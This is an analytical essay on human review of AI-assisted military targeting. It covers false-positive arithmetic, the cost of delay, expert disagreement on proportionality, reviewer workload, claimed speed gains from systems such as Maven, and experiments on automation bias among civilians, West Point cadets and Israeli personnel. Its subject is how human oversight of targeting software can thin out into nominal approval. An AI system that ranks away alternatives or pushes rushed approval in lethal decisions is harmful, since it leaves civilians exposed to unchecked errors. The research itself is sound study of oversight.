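
The objection is right about verifying identity, since the first example depends on the share of fighters in the population and not on how closely people live together. But density and uncertainty often occur together. Schmitt and Schauss describe densely populated areas as prone to uncertainty, partly because some armed groups deliberately fight close to civilians, which makes it harder to verify targets and assess proportionality. Density is also easier to detect, because a map shows that a district is crowded, whereas an overconfident analyst may report no uncertainty at all. Analysts can also be sure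 about the headquarters without knowing who sleeps on the floor above it. It makes more sense to let either density or uncertainty trigger a stricter review than to choose between them.

Another objection is that a reviewer who looks at the same data will repeat the same mistake. In the first example, the one-in-200 case, the classifier flagged 45 fighters and about 100 civilians. Suppose a second check has the same error rates but uses unrelated evidence, such as a person on the ground who knows the neighbourhood. It would confirm about 40 of the fighters and one of the civilians, reducing the share of wrong nominations from 69% to about 2%. It would also wrongly clear four or five fighters.

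If the second reviewer instead opens the same phone record that misled the software, all 100 civilians could be mistaken for targets again. Most real checks probably fall between these extremes, since even a separate source may share an assumption with the first. The objection is a good reason not to measure safety by counting approvals, but review is still worth keeping because the gain from independent evidence is so large.

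### The cost of waiting

Delay can kill people too. If a crew is loading rockets to fire at a town, half an hour of checking may lead to more deaths than it prevents, and soldiers under fire may not have that long. Commenting on the US Department of Defense's 2023 law of war manual, the department's general counsel said the law doesn't prevent "timely decisions" based on good-faith assessments, including in high-intensity conflicts. Schmitt calls this approach sensible in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*.

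Modirzadeh (2025) describes an effort by some military lawyers to prepare the law for large-scale wars, giving priority to speed and commanders' discretion over extensive civilian-protection policies. These lawyers regard some of the limits from recent decades as unsustainable in a war for national survival. Modirzadeh warns that such a war would cause extraordinarily high levels of civilian death and destruction.

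The rule already counts delay as a drawback, and sometimes it will be decisive. But delaying an attack matters militarily only if the target is valid. If 69 of 100 nominations are wrong, 69 of the delays hold up attacks that nobody should make. The most urgent cases also tend to be the clearest, because seeing men load rockets onto a launcher is strong evidence of what they are doing. A suspected fighter asleep at home may be gone tomorrow, but he poses less danger in the next half hour, and his family is probably in the house.

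Forces can also do some of the checking before a decision becomes urgent. Staff who mapped the clinics and counted the residents last month don't have to do so while an aircraft circles. Whether forces have enough people for this depends on workload and the tempo of operations.

### Fighters who hide among civilians

Stricter review near civilians might encourage armed groups to move closer to them. JCFA, an Israeli policy institute, argues that an armed group will use civilians as shields once it realises its opponent is committed to protecting them, and that Hamas and Hezbollah do this. JCFA places the responsibility on whichever side chooses to fight from among civilians. Schmitt and Schauss argue more narrowly that failing to stand out from the population helps a weaker side most when its enemy is trying to obey the law.

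Fighters do have an incentive to stay near civilians, but extra review accounts for only part of it. They gain from having civilians nearby mainly because the law bans excessive harm to those civilians, and that would remain true if a single officer approved every strike in ten seconds. If a garage holds rockets, a check that confirms this doesn't protect it. Extra review can delay a strike, which helps a crew that moves every hour but does almost nothing for a headquarters in a fixed bunker.

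If review were laxer wherever fighters hid among civilians, the civilians whom the fighters had already endangered would also face more mistaken strikes. A family whose building an armed group has taken over did not choose to shield anyone, and the group's conduct does not release the attacker from its own duties.

### Could software distinguish better than people?

Militaries were killing civilians by mistake long before they used AI, and some researchers think AI could reduce these deaths. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) criticises the debate for concentrating on how to keep AI from being indiscriminate and neglecting how AI could protect people. Lewis and Ilachinski's employer, the US research organisation CNA, analysed more than 2,000 incidents of civilian harm from twenty years of military operations and found that each involved at least one of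 12 "pathways to harm" (*Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation*). Engineers could design software to address a specific failure, such as not noticing that someone has walked into view.

Others make similar arguments. The RAND commentary *Bridging Tech and Humanity* (2023) cites an earlier RAND report that traced the Pentagon's failures to protect civilians partly to a lack of data and technology for detecting risks. Margulies's *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (2023) points to software that could tell planners more about civilians' daily routines or flag unexpected people at a target. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports that Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns for fewer civilian casualties, also sees potential for AI to improve militaries' record but wants humans to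 remain accountable.

So far the argument is mostly about what AI could do. CNA (2022) says many of the techniques already exist and are used in other fields. That makes the proposals plausible but doesn't measure their effect on civilian deaths. CNA also says no solution will remove the risk. A post on an ICRC blog urges caution about promoters' claims that AI targeting support makes attacks more precise.

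Suppose engineers cut the classifier's false flags tenfold, as optimists expect, from 1% of civilians to 0.1%. In the one-in-200 case, it would then flag 45 fighters and about 10 civilians, so 18% of its flags would still be wrong. This large improvement would justify less review than before, but it would hardly justify ending review altogether.

A reviewer can be less accurate than the software and still be useful. An analyst who wrongly confirmed 20 of every 100 civilians would have a much higher error rate than the software, but would still remove 80 of every 100 wrongly flagged civilians if the analyst's mistakes were unrelated to the software's. Software can also be part of a stricter review. A program that monitors the street until impact and alerts the crew when children appear would raise *c*, as long as the crew can still call off the strike.

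### How far experts disagree about proportionality

The rule for when review is worthwhile assumes that there is an error to catch. The garage either holds rockets or it doesn't, even if nobody can find out in time. But whether fourteen expected deaths would be excessive is a matter of judgement, and experiments suggest that well-qualified people judge such cases very differently.

In *Unreliable Protection* (2020), De Wijze, Statman and colleagues tested how reliably people apply the proportionality principle. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who specialise in the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 US citizens. They read two wartime scenarios and answered questions about how much civilian harm would be legitimate in each. The researchers looked at whether the experts' answers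 converged, whether answers changed with the relevant facts, and how well people resisted biases.

Academics and officers, unlike the lay people, responded well to the relevant facts and understood the principle in the abstract. But neither group came reasonably close to agreeing among themselves. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, said the team had hoped experts would help them find how many civilian casualties a given military value permits, "but they couldn't."

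These were written scenarios, and officers who serve in one headquarters, share its rules and can question its intelligence staff might agree more often. Still, *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up, argues that the disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can offer any practical guidance.

*Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2016) reports an earlier experiment, run in 2013, in which 331 Israeli lawyers, legal academics and law students each read one of sixteen versions of a plan to kill suspected terrorists in Gaza. The versions varied the purpose of the strike and the danger to other people. Participants were 23.7 percentage points more likely to judge the plan proportional when the targeted car was outside an urban area, so they did take danger to bystanders into account. But telling them that the strike would prevent a more severe attack made no significant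 difference, although a proportionality judgment is supposed to weigh harm to civilians against military advantage. The researchers acknowledge that their wording or sample size may explain this.

Political outlook was associated with a larger gap in judgments than the car's location was. Hawks judged the plan proportional about 91% of the time, centrists 78% and doves 52%. This is a correlation, since politics can't be assigned at random, and the results come from hypothetical cases in one country. But if a similar pattern holds in a real headquarters, whether a strike is approved may depend more on who is on duty than on whether the target is in a city.

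The experiment also compared a short legal test with a longer one. Under the short test, participants judged only whether the benefit justified the harm. The longer one also required a worthy goal, an effective plan and the least harmful practical means. Plans passed the longer test much less often, but participants' judgements were no more responsive to the facts and no less tied to their politics. By analogy, adding steps to a review might stop more strikes without making reviewers better at telling which ones to stop. That would still spare some civilians, but it would also block more strikes on valid targets than the number of steps would suggest.

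This supports extra fact-checking more strongly than extra opinions about proportionality. Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute concludes from the 2020 results that, since experts can't agree on a number, the proportionality principle should focus on the process before an attack and the investigation afterwards. Several reviewers who judge a case separately could at least reveal a disagreement that a single approval would hide.

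### When numbers crowd out judgement

Critics think that trying to settle this disagreement by giving reviewers more numbers would make things worse. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* traces the habit of turning such decisions into calculations back to the Vietnam War, when the US military scored villages on enemy presence and government control. Officials supplied subjective or manipulated inputs, and the scores did not reflect conditions on the ground. The article warns that AI spreads the same habit faster and further, and makes the results look more objective than they are.

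People tend to anchor on the first figure they see, so an officer who reads "eight expected deaths" may adjust only to nine or ten when new evidence points to thirty. If approval depends on a casualty threshold, officers may start to treat any number below it as acceptable. They may also overlook harms that are hard to count, such as trauma, displacement or the loss of a family's livelihood, because the form has no field for them. According to the Asser Institute (2023), legal researcher Taylor Woodcock concludes that decision-support systems cannot currently make the contextual and value judgements that proportionality requires.

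The experiments don't refute this critique, but they make its remedy, relying on human judgement, less reassuring because that judgement varies so much. Two reviewers may agree that the harm would be "moderate" when one means two deaths and the other means twenty. A written numerical estimate at least gives a second reviewer something specific to dispute.

The critique also applies to the rule for when review is worthwhile, because that rule is a formula too. Nobody can measure *c* for a particular reviewer on a particular night, and people will disagree about how to value *H*. Schmitt and Schauss give a similar warning about their own formulae, which they offer as a way to think about how the parts of a decision interact, not to calculate the answer. The rule can help a force decide where to put its reviewers, but a commander can't use it to determine whether the strike on the garage would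 be proportionate.

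## How the speed of operations limits review

How long staff can spend reviewing a strike depends partly on how long the target will stay in place. A force can plan an attack on a bridge or a headquarters days or weeks ahead, which gives staff time to ask intelligence agencies to vet the target, wait for another drone pass and finish a full collateral damage estimate. A time-sensitive target, such as a mobile rocket launcher, is one that the force must attack soon or lose. US forces usually handle these targets through a faster process called dynamic targeting.

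Cummings and Guerlain describe an extreme case in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*. In the early 2000s the US Navy was developing the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight. Some targets would be known before launch, but others, such as an air-defence launcher, might reveal their position only when they began transmitting, with the missiles already in the air. An operator would then have a few minutes to pick a missile while it could still reach the new target.

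That deadline depends on the missile's fuel, not on how hard the target is to check. A launcher in a crowded street needs more checking than one in a desert, but it may drive off just as quickly.

### A hundred nominations a day

Some reports from Gaza give a figure of 20 seconds to review each nomination. If software and analysts produce 100 nominations a day, one officer working at that speed could review them all in 33 minutes. At 30 minutes each, the same list would take 50 hours, or a little over six eight-hour shifts without breaks.

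Suppose the force has four reviewers who each take 30 minutes to check a nomination, so together they can check 64 a day. The force has four ways to deal with the rest, and all of them get harder if better software doubles the number of nominations.

| Response | 100 nominations a day | 200 nominations a day |
|---|---|---|
| Keep 30-minute checks and accept a backlog | Backlog grows by 36 a day | Backlog grows by 136 a day |
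| Shorten every check | About 19 minutes each | Under 10 minutes each |
| Add reviewers | 7 in total | 13 in total |
| Strike fewer targets | 36 dropped without review | 136 dropped without review |

A backlog makes the evidence older. After a week at 100 nominations a day, 252 would be waiting, which is about four days' work, and by then the garage may be back in civilian use. Adding reviewers only works if the force also has enough translators, lawyers and drones to support them. Dropping the lowest-ranked nominations loses little if the ranking is good. Shortening the checks is probably the most tempting response, because it needs no new staff and the log will still record that a person approved every strike.

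A force with enough reviewers for its average workload can still run short, because nominations arrive unevenly. In the simplest standard model of a queue, with one reviewer, random arrivals and checks that average 30 minutes, a nomination waits an average of half an hour if the reviewer is busy half the time, and four and a half hours if the reviewer is busy 90% of the time. A force that wants urgent nominations checked both quickly and properly therefore has to employ reviewers who are sometimes idle, or review urgent cases first and make the others wait longer.

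The number of strikes per day doesn't by itself establish how carefully anyone reviewed the targets. An essay in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, calculates that the widely cited pace of 1,000 strikes in 24 hours during the 2026 war between the United States and Iran leaves about 86 seconds per decision. That would be true if one reviewer handled every decision in turn. Twenty teams working in parallel around the clock would have almost 29 minutes for each, and staff may have reviewed many of the targets before the war began.

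### Claimed gains in speed

The best-known evidence that software speeds up targeting comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which helped develop the Maven Smart System in the Scarlet Dragon exercises. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Iraq cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many regard it as the most efficient in US military history.

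Probasco's team interviewed current and former members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and attended one development exercise. The study mainly covers how the corps got the software built, and it leaves out operational details because US forces still use the system. Probasco doesn't define "performance", so the comparison could refer to the number of targets, the time per target or something else. The comparison also came from people who had worked on the system, and from exercises in which units fired at practice targets with no civilians living in them.

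Some of the gain may well have made targeting more accurate. According to Probasco, staff without Maven do much of the work by hand and can make errors at many points between collecting the data and matching a weapon to the target. But a cell that replaces hundreds of people who copied coordinates between systems does not necessarily get better at judging who is in a building.

Army leaders hope that firing units will eventually make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If each decision took one reviewer 30 minutes, 500 reviewers would have to work at once. A cell of 20 people who did nothing else could give each decision 72 seconds of one person's time.

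Later claims are larger and harder to check. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the first day of strikes on Iran as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but doesn't explain how anyone measured the earlier limit. It also cites an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, who told the journalist Katrina Manson that large language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from software that recognises objects in images. Ukrainian accounts of targeting software describe decisions that once took hours and now take minutes. A drop like that could come entirely from moving data faster, or partly from checking less, and readers can't tell which from the total time alone.

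CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing analytical rigour, but it gives no error rates. One of the few public figures on accuracy comes from *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, which reports that the software identified objects in tests about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for analysts working with the corps. The software did worse outside deserts, which dominated its training data. The current version is probably better, because CSIS reports dramatic improvement since the 2023–2024 exercises. Still, if software is faster than analysts but less accurate, reviewers have more nominations to check and more mistakes to find.

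### The military case for speed

A slow process can miss the target and hit someone else. Suppose a launcher stays in a yard for 20 minutes. If staff need 12 minutes to find and identify it and 5 to approve the strike, and the weapon takes 10 to arrive, the weapon lands 7 minutes after the launcher has gone and hits whoever is in the yard by then. If software cuts the first step to 2 minutes, the weapon arrives 3 minutes before the launcher leaves. In this case a faster process is better for civilians too, as long as the identification is right.

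Some attacks leave no time for a person to approve each response. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) accepts that machines may need to act faster than people can against incoming missiles or drone swarms. This is a concession, because Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, generally wants to protect commanders' judgement. It doesn't apply to the garage, where the target is a building full of people and no missile or drone is in the air yet.

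Speed also matters because the enemy may be fast. If one side's artillery can find and hit a battery in five minutes and the other side needs fifteen, the slower side loses its guns, so neither side can safely slow down alone. The essay in War on the Rocks calls this reasoning incomplete rather than wrong. It argues that Western armed forces have to keep pace, but would lose the trust of allies and voters if they gave up effective oversight to do so.

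The Pentagon has made the competitive argument official policy. In an AI strategy issued in January 2026, it told senior leaders that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). The strategy doesn't define alignment. The Pentagon also ordered its AI office to create "operational cycle-time metrics" for seven leading projects and report on them every month. One of the projects, Agent Network, will develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, including the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

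Much of the strategy is about buying and fielding software faster, not approving strikes faster, but it could still make review harder. The Department of War wants to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of their public release, so reviewers who have learned where one model tends to go wrong may soon be working with another. The strategy also lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding, and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. If developers test less before fielding, reviewers have to catch more errors during operations. The public text calls for monthly figures on speed but not on how many errors reviewers catch.

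Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a hearing in September told some members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

### What happens to the time saved

Faster detection doesn't have to mean shorter review. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said in a March 2026 interview that before software like Maven, analysts spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. His figures are a rough recollection, but they suggest that software may save analysts a lot of time on gathering data.

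Suppose an analyst used to spend 100 minutes on a nomination, 97 gathering data and three analysing it, and software cuts the gathering to seven minutes. With the same staff, the force could keep the three minutes of analysis and handle ten times as many nominations. It could also keep the old number and spend 93 minutes analysing each, or double the number and spend 43 minutes on each. A force that measures success by cycle time or targets per day is likely to drift towards the first choice, which adds no time for review. In the Scarlet Dragon exercises, according to Probasco, the corps's commander judged the developers' progress by the efficiency of targeting.

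The software could also help with the checking. The War on the Rocks essay proposes using AI as a permanent opponent inside the process, testing each recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria while staff prepare the strike. It might find a new clinic in a block of flats, or a similar strike that went wrong last year. The essay acknowledges that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved. A second program trained on the same data might also repeat the first one's mistakes.

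### Experiments on time pressure

Researchers in the 2000s tested how people use automated aids in targeting tasks. The software was much simpler than today's and most of the participants were students, so the results are more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for measuring what soldiers do now.

Cummings and Guerlain gave 64 engineering undergraduates a printed table of missiles in flight and asked them to choose which one to redirect to a newly discovered target. Each student did this once with symbols that ranked the three possible missiles and once without. The symbols made students significantly faster but not significantly more accurate. For half of the students, the scenario included intelligence that the ranking algorithm couldn't take into account and that made its recommendation wrong. These students gave wrong answers significantly more often than the students who had good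 advice. They were no slower, which suggests the conflict between the intelligence and the ranking didn't make them stop and think.

The additional intelligence may simply have made the problem harder, and the researchers acknowledge that their test doesn't establish cause and effect. Still, they were worried enough to leave recommendations out of the next prototype. The software would do the tedious work of finding every missile that could reach the target, and the operator would choose among them without a ranking. Nobody in the experiment had to decide whether the target was military, which is harder than choosing a missile.

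In a 2009 experiment, *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues analysed how 16 people, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, matched missiles to missions on a screen. Everyone had five minutes. In the high-pressure version, new orders after three and a half minutes reversed the missions' priorities, which left 90 seconds to redo the plan. The odds of participants using the automatic matching tool more often were about twice as high in this version (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.4), and their overall scores didn't differ significantly.

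The researchers concluded that time pressure increases the use of automation. But their design can't fully separate the effect of haste from that of the new orders, because anyone who had already used the tool had a reason to run it again when the priorities changed. Using it more wasn't necessarily a mistake. The tool's plans always met the fixed requirements, and the participant with the best score under pressure accepted its plan and then improved one part by hand. Others refused to use the tool because they thought they could do better themselves. Several said afterwards that they should have used it but had been under too much pressure to think clearly. Time pressure may therefore lead some people to use the software more and leave others unable to use it well.

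Research outside the military is also mixed on how time pressure affects people's reliance on tools. *Offloading Score* (2026), a study of programmers, cites seven earlier studies as robust evidence that people rely more on external tools under time pressure. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, describes an experiment in which people were more likely to accept AI recommendations when they had more time to decide. More time therefore doesn't guarantee more scepticism, though it isn't an error to accept good advice after thinking about it.

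When reviewers have time to look at a case may matter as well as how much time they have. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on ambulance crews, summarises findings that people rely more on AI suggestions if they have had little time to look at the case beforehand, and follow them less blindly if they have enough time afterwards. If the same is true of targeting, an analyst should watch the video of a garage before the AI labels it a "rocket workshop", and have time to watch it again afterwards.

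### More lawful targets, fewer practical limits

Legal scholars Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky argue that speed could increase civilian deaths even if reviewers caught every error (summarised in Shereshevsky 2026, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*). The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them. Armed forces often hold back because an attack seems wrong or unwise, or because they can't find and strike every lawful target. Targeting software weakens this last limit, so forces can come much closer to the maximum destruction the law allows, especially in bitter wars where nobody is inclined to hold back for other reasons.

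Shereshevsky imagines a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets a year and a system that finds 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. If each strike killed two civilians and was proportionate, striking all the targets would kill 200 civilians a year in the first case and more than 36,000 in the second. The proportionality rule generally applies to each attack separately, so the higher total would not make the strikes unlawful.

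Careful review also limits the number of strikes, even when no one intends it to. Seven reviewers working eight-hour shifts and spending 30 minutes on each nomination can approve at most 112 strikes a day. Cutting each review to 20 seconds largely removes that limit and makes errors harder to catch.

Finding targets may not be the main constraint, however. An air force with enough bombs for ten strikes a day can't carry out 50 just because it has 50 targets, though it could pick the ten with the fewest civilians nearby. The most valuable targets also tend to come first. If the 10,000th target is a lone lookout, the military advantage of attacking him is small, and a commander who applied the proportionality rule strictly could accept only very little civilian harm.

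Shereshevsky acknowledges that the argument is theoretical and that it is unclear whether armies in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without the software. He and Shany suggest stricter proportionality rules for strikes that depend on the software, such as presuming a strike is illegal if civilian harm exceeds a fixed level. A longer review wouldn't address their concern on its own, because a reviewer looking for errors has no reason to reject a lawful strike.

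### The options a commander never sees

Talbert argues that software can narrow a decision before the commander considers it. A commander with automation bias sees several possible targets but gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. In what Talbert calls the triage trap, the system shows only its best candidate, which the commander can approve or reject.

In the garage example, the screen might show one building labelled as a rocket workshop and three aircraft that could hit it. It might not show that the trucks could belong to a delivery company, that a patrol could stop them on the road out of town, or that two more nights of surveillance would probably establish whether the label is right. Even a commander who doubted the label might not think of using a patrol.

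Some filtering is unavoidable. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of Maxar's images. Human staff also leave options out when they draw up shortlists, but a commander can ask them what they left out and why. Software may keep no usable record of the options it ranked too low to display. Talbert thinks military doctrine should specify when a system must show alternatives and uncertainty, even if that takes longer.

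Some reasons not to strike will never be in the sensor data. According to the War on the Rocks essay, British legal advisers consider whether a strike could comply with the law, and policy advisers consider whether it should go ahead. The essay gives the hypothetical example of an enemy commander in a crowded district who is about to move and is also in secret ceasefire talks. Striking him would be lawful but would almost certainly end the talks. Software that ranks targets by military value would put him near the top, and someone who knows about the talks would need enough time to object.

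Talbert relies mostly on an argument about how institutions behave, and offers a training exercise as an illustration. He played on the enemy side, which was using an AI system to search a hotel's camera footage for a member of the other team. The man left by a side exit in a simple disguise with his head down, and the system ranked that camera's footage below more confident matches from elsewhere. An analyst rewound the footage only after another sensor suggested that the man had left, and then recognised his uneven walk. The analyst needed a reason to doubt the ranking, access to the original video and time to watch it. With 20 seconds, the analyst would have seen only the matches at the top of the screen.

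## Experiments on whether military personnel follow automated advice

Extra time helps only if reviewers use it to question the software, and some may accept its answer no matter how long they look. The time-pressure experiments from the 2000s mostly tested students. Researchers have since tested cadets, trainee officers and Israeli military personnel, with mixed results. Some participants followed wrong advice, some trusted advice less because it came from a machine, and in one study the advice made no measurable difference.

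To measure automation bias directly, researchers have to give people some wrong advice and count how often they accept it. To measure algorithm aversion, they need correct advice that contradicts what the person already thinks. An experiment that only compares people's trust in a machine with their trust in a human analyst measures neither, because people could trust the machine less and still trust both too much.

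### The nine-country experiment

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested members of the public, whose results are a useful baseline for the military studies. In 2022 they surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The samples were nationally representative except in China and Russia, where they covered only urban adults.

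Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided from the shape of the wings and tail whether each one belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy. They began with five practice rounds, which had no time limit and gave immediate feedback. In the next ten rounds, they had ten or seven seconds to answer, and some of the identifying features were partly or fully hidden. After most first answers, a supposed team member recommended an answer, and participants could keep their own or change it.

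The researchers randomly varied whether this team member was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and whether the recommendation was right. They also varied whether a short description said the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or was still in testing. Participants received no advice in about one round in nine.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, how often they switched depended on how much they already knew about AI. In the researchers' statistical model, people with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of switching. The chance rose to 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. The estimate for people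 with the most background rests on few participants, though, as only 25 of roughly 9,000 answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

Telling participants that the algorithm was well tested also made those with above-average trust in AI substantially more likely to switch, but it made little difference to those with below-average trust. Participants with perfect practice scores switched about 24% of the time when the adviser was described as a well-trained human analyst, compared with about 20% for a well-tested algorithm and 16% for one still in testing.

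Switching answers isn't always automation bias, since someone who moves from a wrong answer to a right one has used the advice well. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely above the 2.5 expected from chance, and a person who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. Background in AI seems to have helped people choose when to switch. Among those who had done badly during practice, the share of AI-prompted changes that corrected a mistake, rather than introducing one, rose from about half to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

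Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to expect military personnel to perform this task differently from the public, and they later tested that assumption with a colleague.

### The West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Their paper, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), compares the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

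There were plausible reasons to expect either officers or cadets to rely more on the AI. Officers are under pressure to decide quickly, may know how fallible they are, and may not understand the technology. But cadets expect to use such tools in combat one day, and West Point teaches all of them something about AI and its limits.

The cadets followed wrong AI advice less often than the civilians did. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the answer themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9% of trials, against 9.0% for the civilians. After the researchers used a statistical model to adjust for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI, the estimated rates were 8.3% for the cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the civilians (15.0% to 21.3%).

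The higher pair of percentages is double the lower pair because the denominators differ, not because of the adjustment. The lower pair are shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right, so there was no error to follow. The higher pair are shares of only the trials with wrong advice, which made up about half the total because the researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random. The cadets switched to a wrong answer 20 times in 516 AI-advised trials. If about 258 of those trials had wrong advice, that is 7.8%, close to the modelled figure.

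The wrong advice was more persuasive than even the higher percentages suggest, because they include participants whose first answer was already wrong and who had no reason to change it when the AI's advice matched it. The fairest test covers only people who started with the right answer and then received wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues don't report that figure, but practice scores allow a rough estimate. Cadets got 77% of the practice aircraft right and civilians 52%.

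| Share of trials in which people switched to the AI's wrong answer | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| All easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Only trials with wrong advice (modelled) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Only trials with wrong advice and a right first answer (rough estimate) | about 10% | about 35% |

The last row could be quite inaccurate, since the real rounds had a time limit and the practice rounds didn't. But it suggests that the difference between the groups may be larger than the published percentages imply.

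By the same arithmetic, most of the cadets' final mistakes in trials with wrong advice would have come from their own misreading of the aircraft rather than from automation bias. Out of 100 such trials, they would have started with about 23 wrong answers and added about eight by following the AI. Similarly, an analyst who never defers to software can still approve a strike on the wrong garage if the analyst can't tell a rocket workshop from a repair shop.

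### Did the cadets reject good advice?

Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the civilians'. Taken at face value, these figures mean that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice, and that whatever protected the cadets from automation bias did not reduce their algorithm aversion.

The aversion figures almost certainly include many people who agreed with the AI. The researchers counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it, and as averse if they did not follow correct advice. A cadet who correctly identified an enemy aircraft, received the same answer from the AI and did not change it would therefore count as averse.

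The totals are hard to explain otherwise. The researchers recorded 229 cases of aversion among the cadets, but only about 258 of their trials had correct advice. The cadets would therefore have rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations, although they could identify most of the aircraft unaided. If they started with the right answer as often as in practice, they had nothing to correct in about 199 of the 258 trials. Excluding those trials, they would have rejected about 30 of 59 useful corrections, or half. The same calculation for the civilians gives about 304 of 382, or four in five.

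So the cadets may have been less averse to the AI's advice than the civilians, as the researchers had predicted before they saw the data. This reconstruction is rough, because the cadets' estimated rejection rate would move by about 15 percentage points if ten more or ten fewer of their trials had correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from other reasons for not switching, such as confidence in one's first answer. Separate counts for people whose first answer was right and people whose first answer was wrong would resolve much of this uncertainty.

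### What made the cadets different

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' better performance, but say they can't prove it. The cadets did know more about AI, with about 14% answering both factual questions correctly, compared with fewer than 1% of participants in the original survey. They were also more sceptical of it. Civilians tended to agree that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed.

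When the model included both the civilians and the West Point cadets, attending West Point was the only significant predictor of following wrong advice. The cadets' odds of doing so were about 60% lower. Background in AI, trust in AI, practice scores, age and sex were not significant predictors. Other differences between the groups could explain the result. The civilians came from nine countries and answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT. The cadets attended one American academy and answered three years later, after their course director had emailed them and offered a small bonus mark. They may have tried harder, and the 55% of invited cadets who didn't complete the survey may have been less interested in the subject.

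Cadets also do not approve strikes. Most of the participants were in their early twenties and had not yet commanded anyone. The researchers want similar experiments with experienced officers, non-commissioned officers and members of other branches, who may be more or less prone to these errors.

Participants in the experiment committed to an answer before they saw the advice, and the screen reminded them of that answer before they made a final choice. This probably helped protect all of them from following wrong advice. An analyst who opens a nomination usually sees the software's label first, and so has no earlier judgement to return to. The experiment also tested only one form of automation bias, following wrong advice, so it couldn't show whether people miss what the software fails to flag, such as children crossing the yard.

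### What a claim of testing does

The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when their adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference (6.5% against 6.1%). Neither factor affected how often the matched civilians switched. The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high as these, without explanation. In both sets of figures, the cadets switched much less often than the civilians.

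Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' response as a sign of justified confidence. The response was reasonable, because a well-tested system should be right more often. But in this experiment the researchers varied the description and the correctness of the advice independently, so the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the one still in testing. The cadets gave more weight to a claim that carried no information about accuracy, and they had no way of knowing that.

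Real reviewers are in a similar position when a supplier or headquarters tells them that software has passed its tests. The claim may be true for vehicles in open desert but not for the crowded district around the garage. A truthful warning that nobody has tested the software in such a district might make officers like these cadets more careful, but because they respond to what they are told, a misleading assurance is also more dangerous.

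### Israeli personnel and expected civilian harm

*Black Box Warfare* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, published online July 2026) comes closest of the military experiments to an actual strike decision. In its two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a detailed replica of a real decision-support system for targeting. In the abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers report "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially where a strike would cause high collateral damage.

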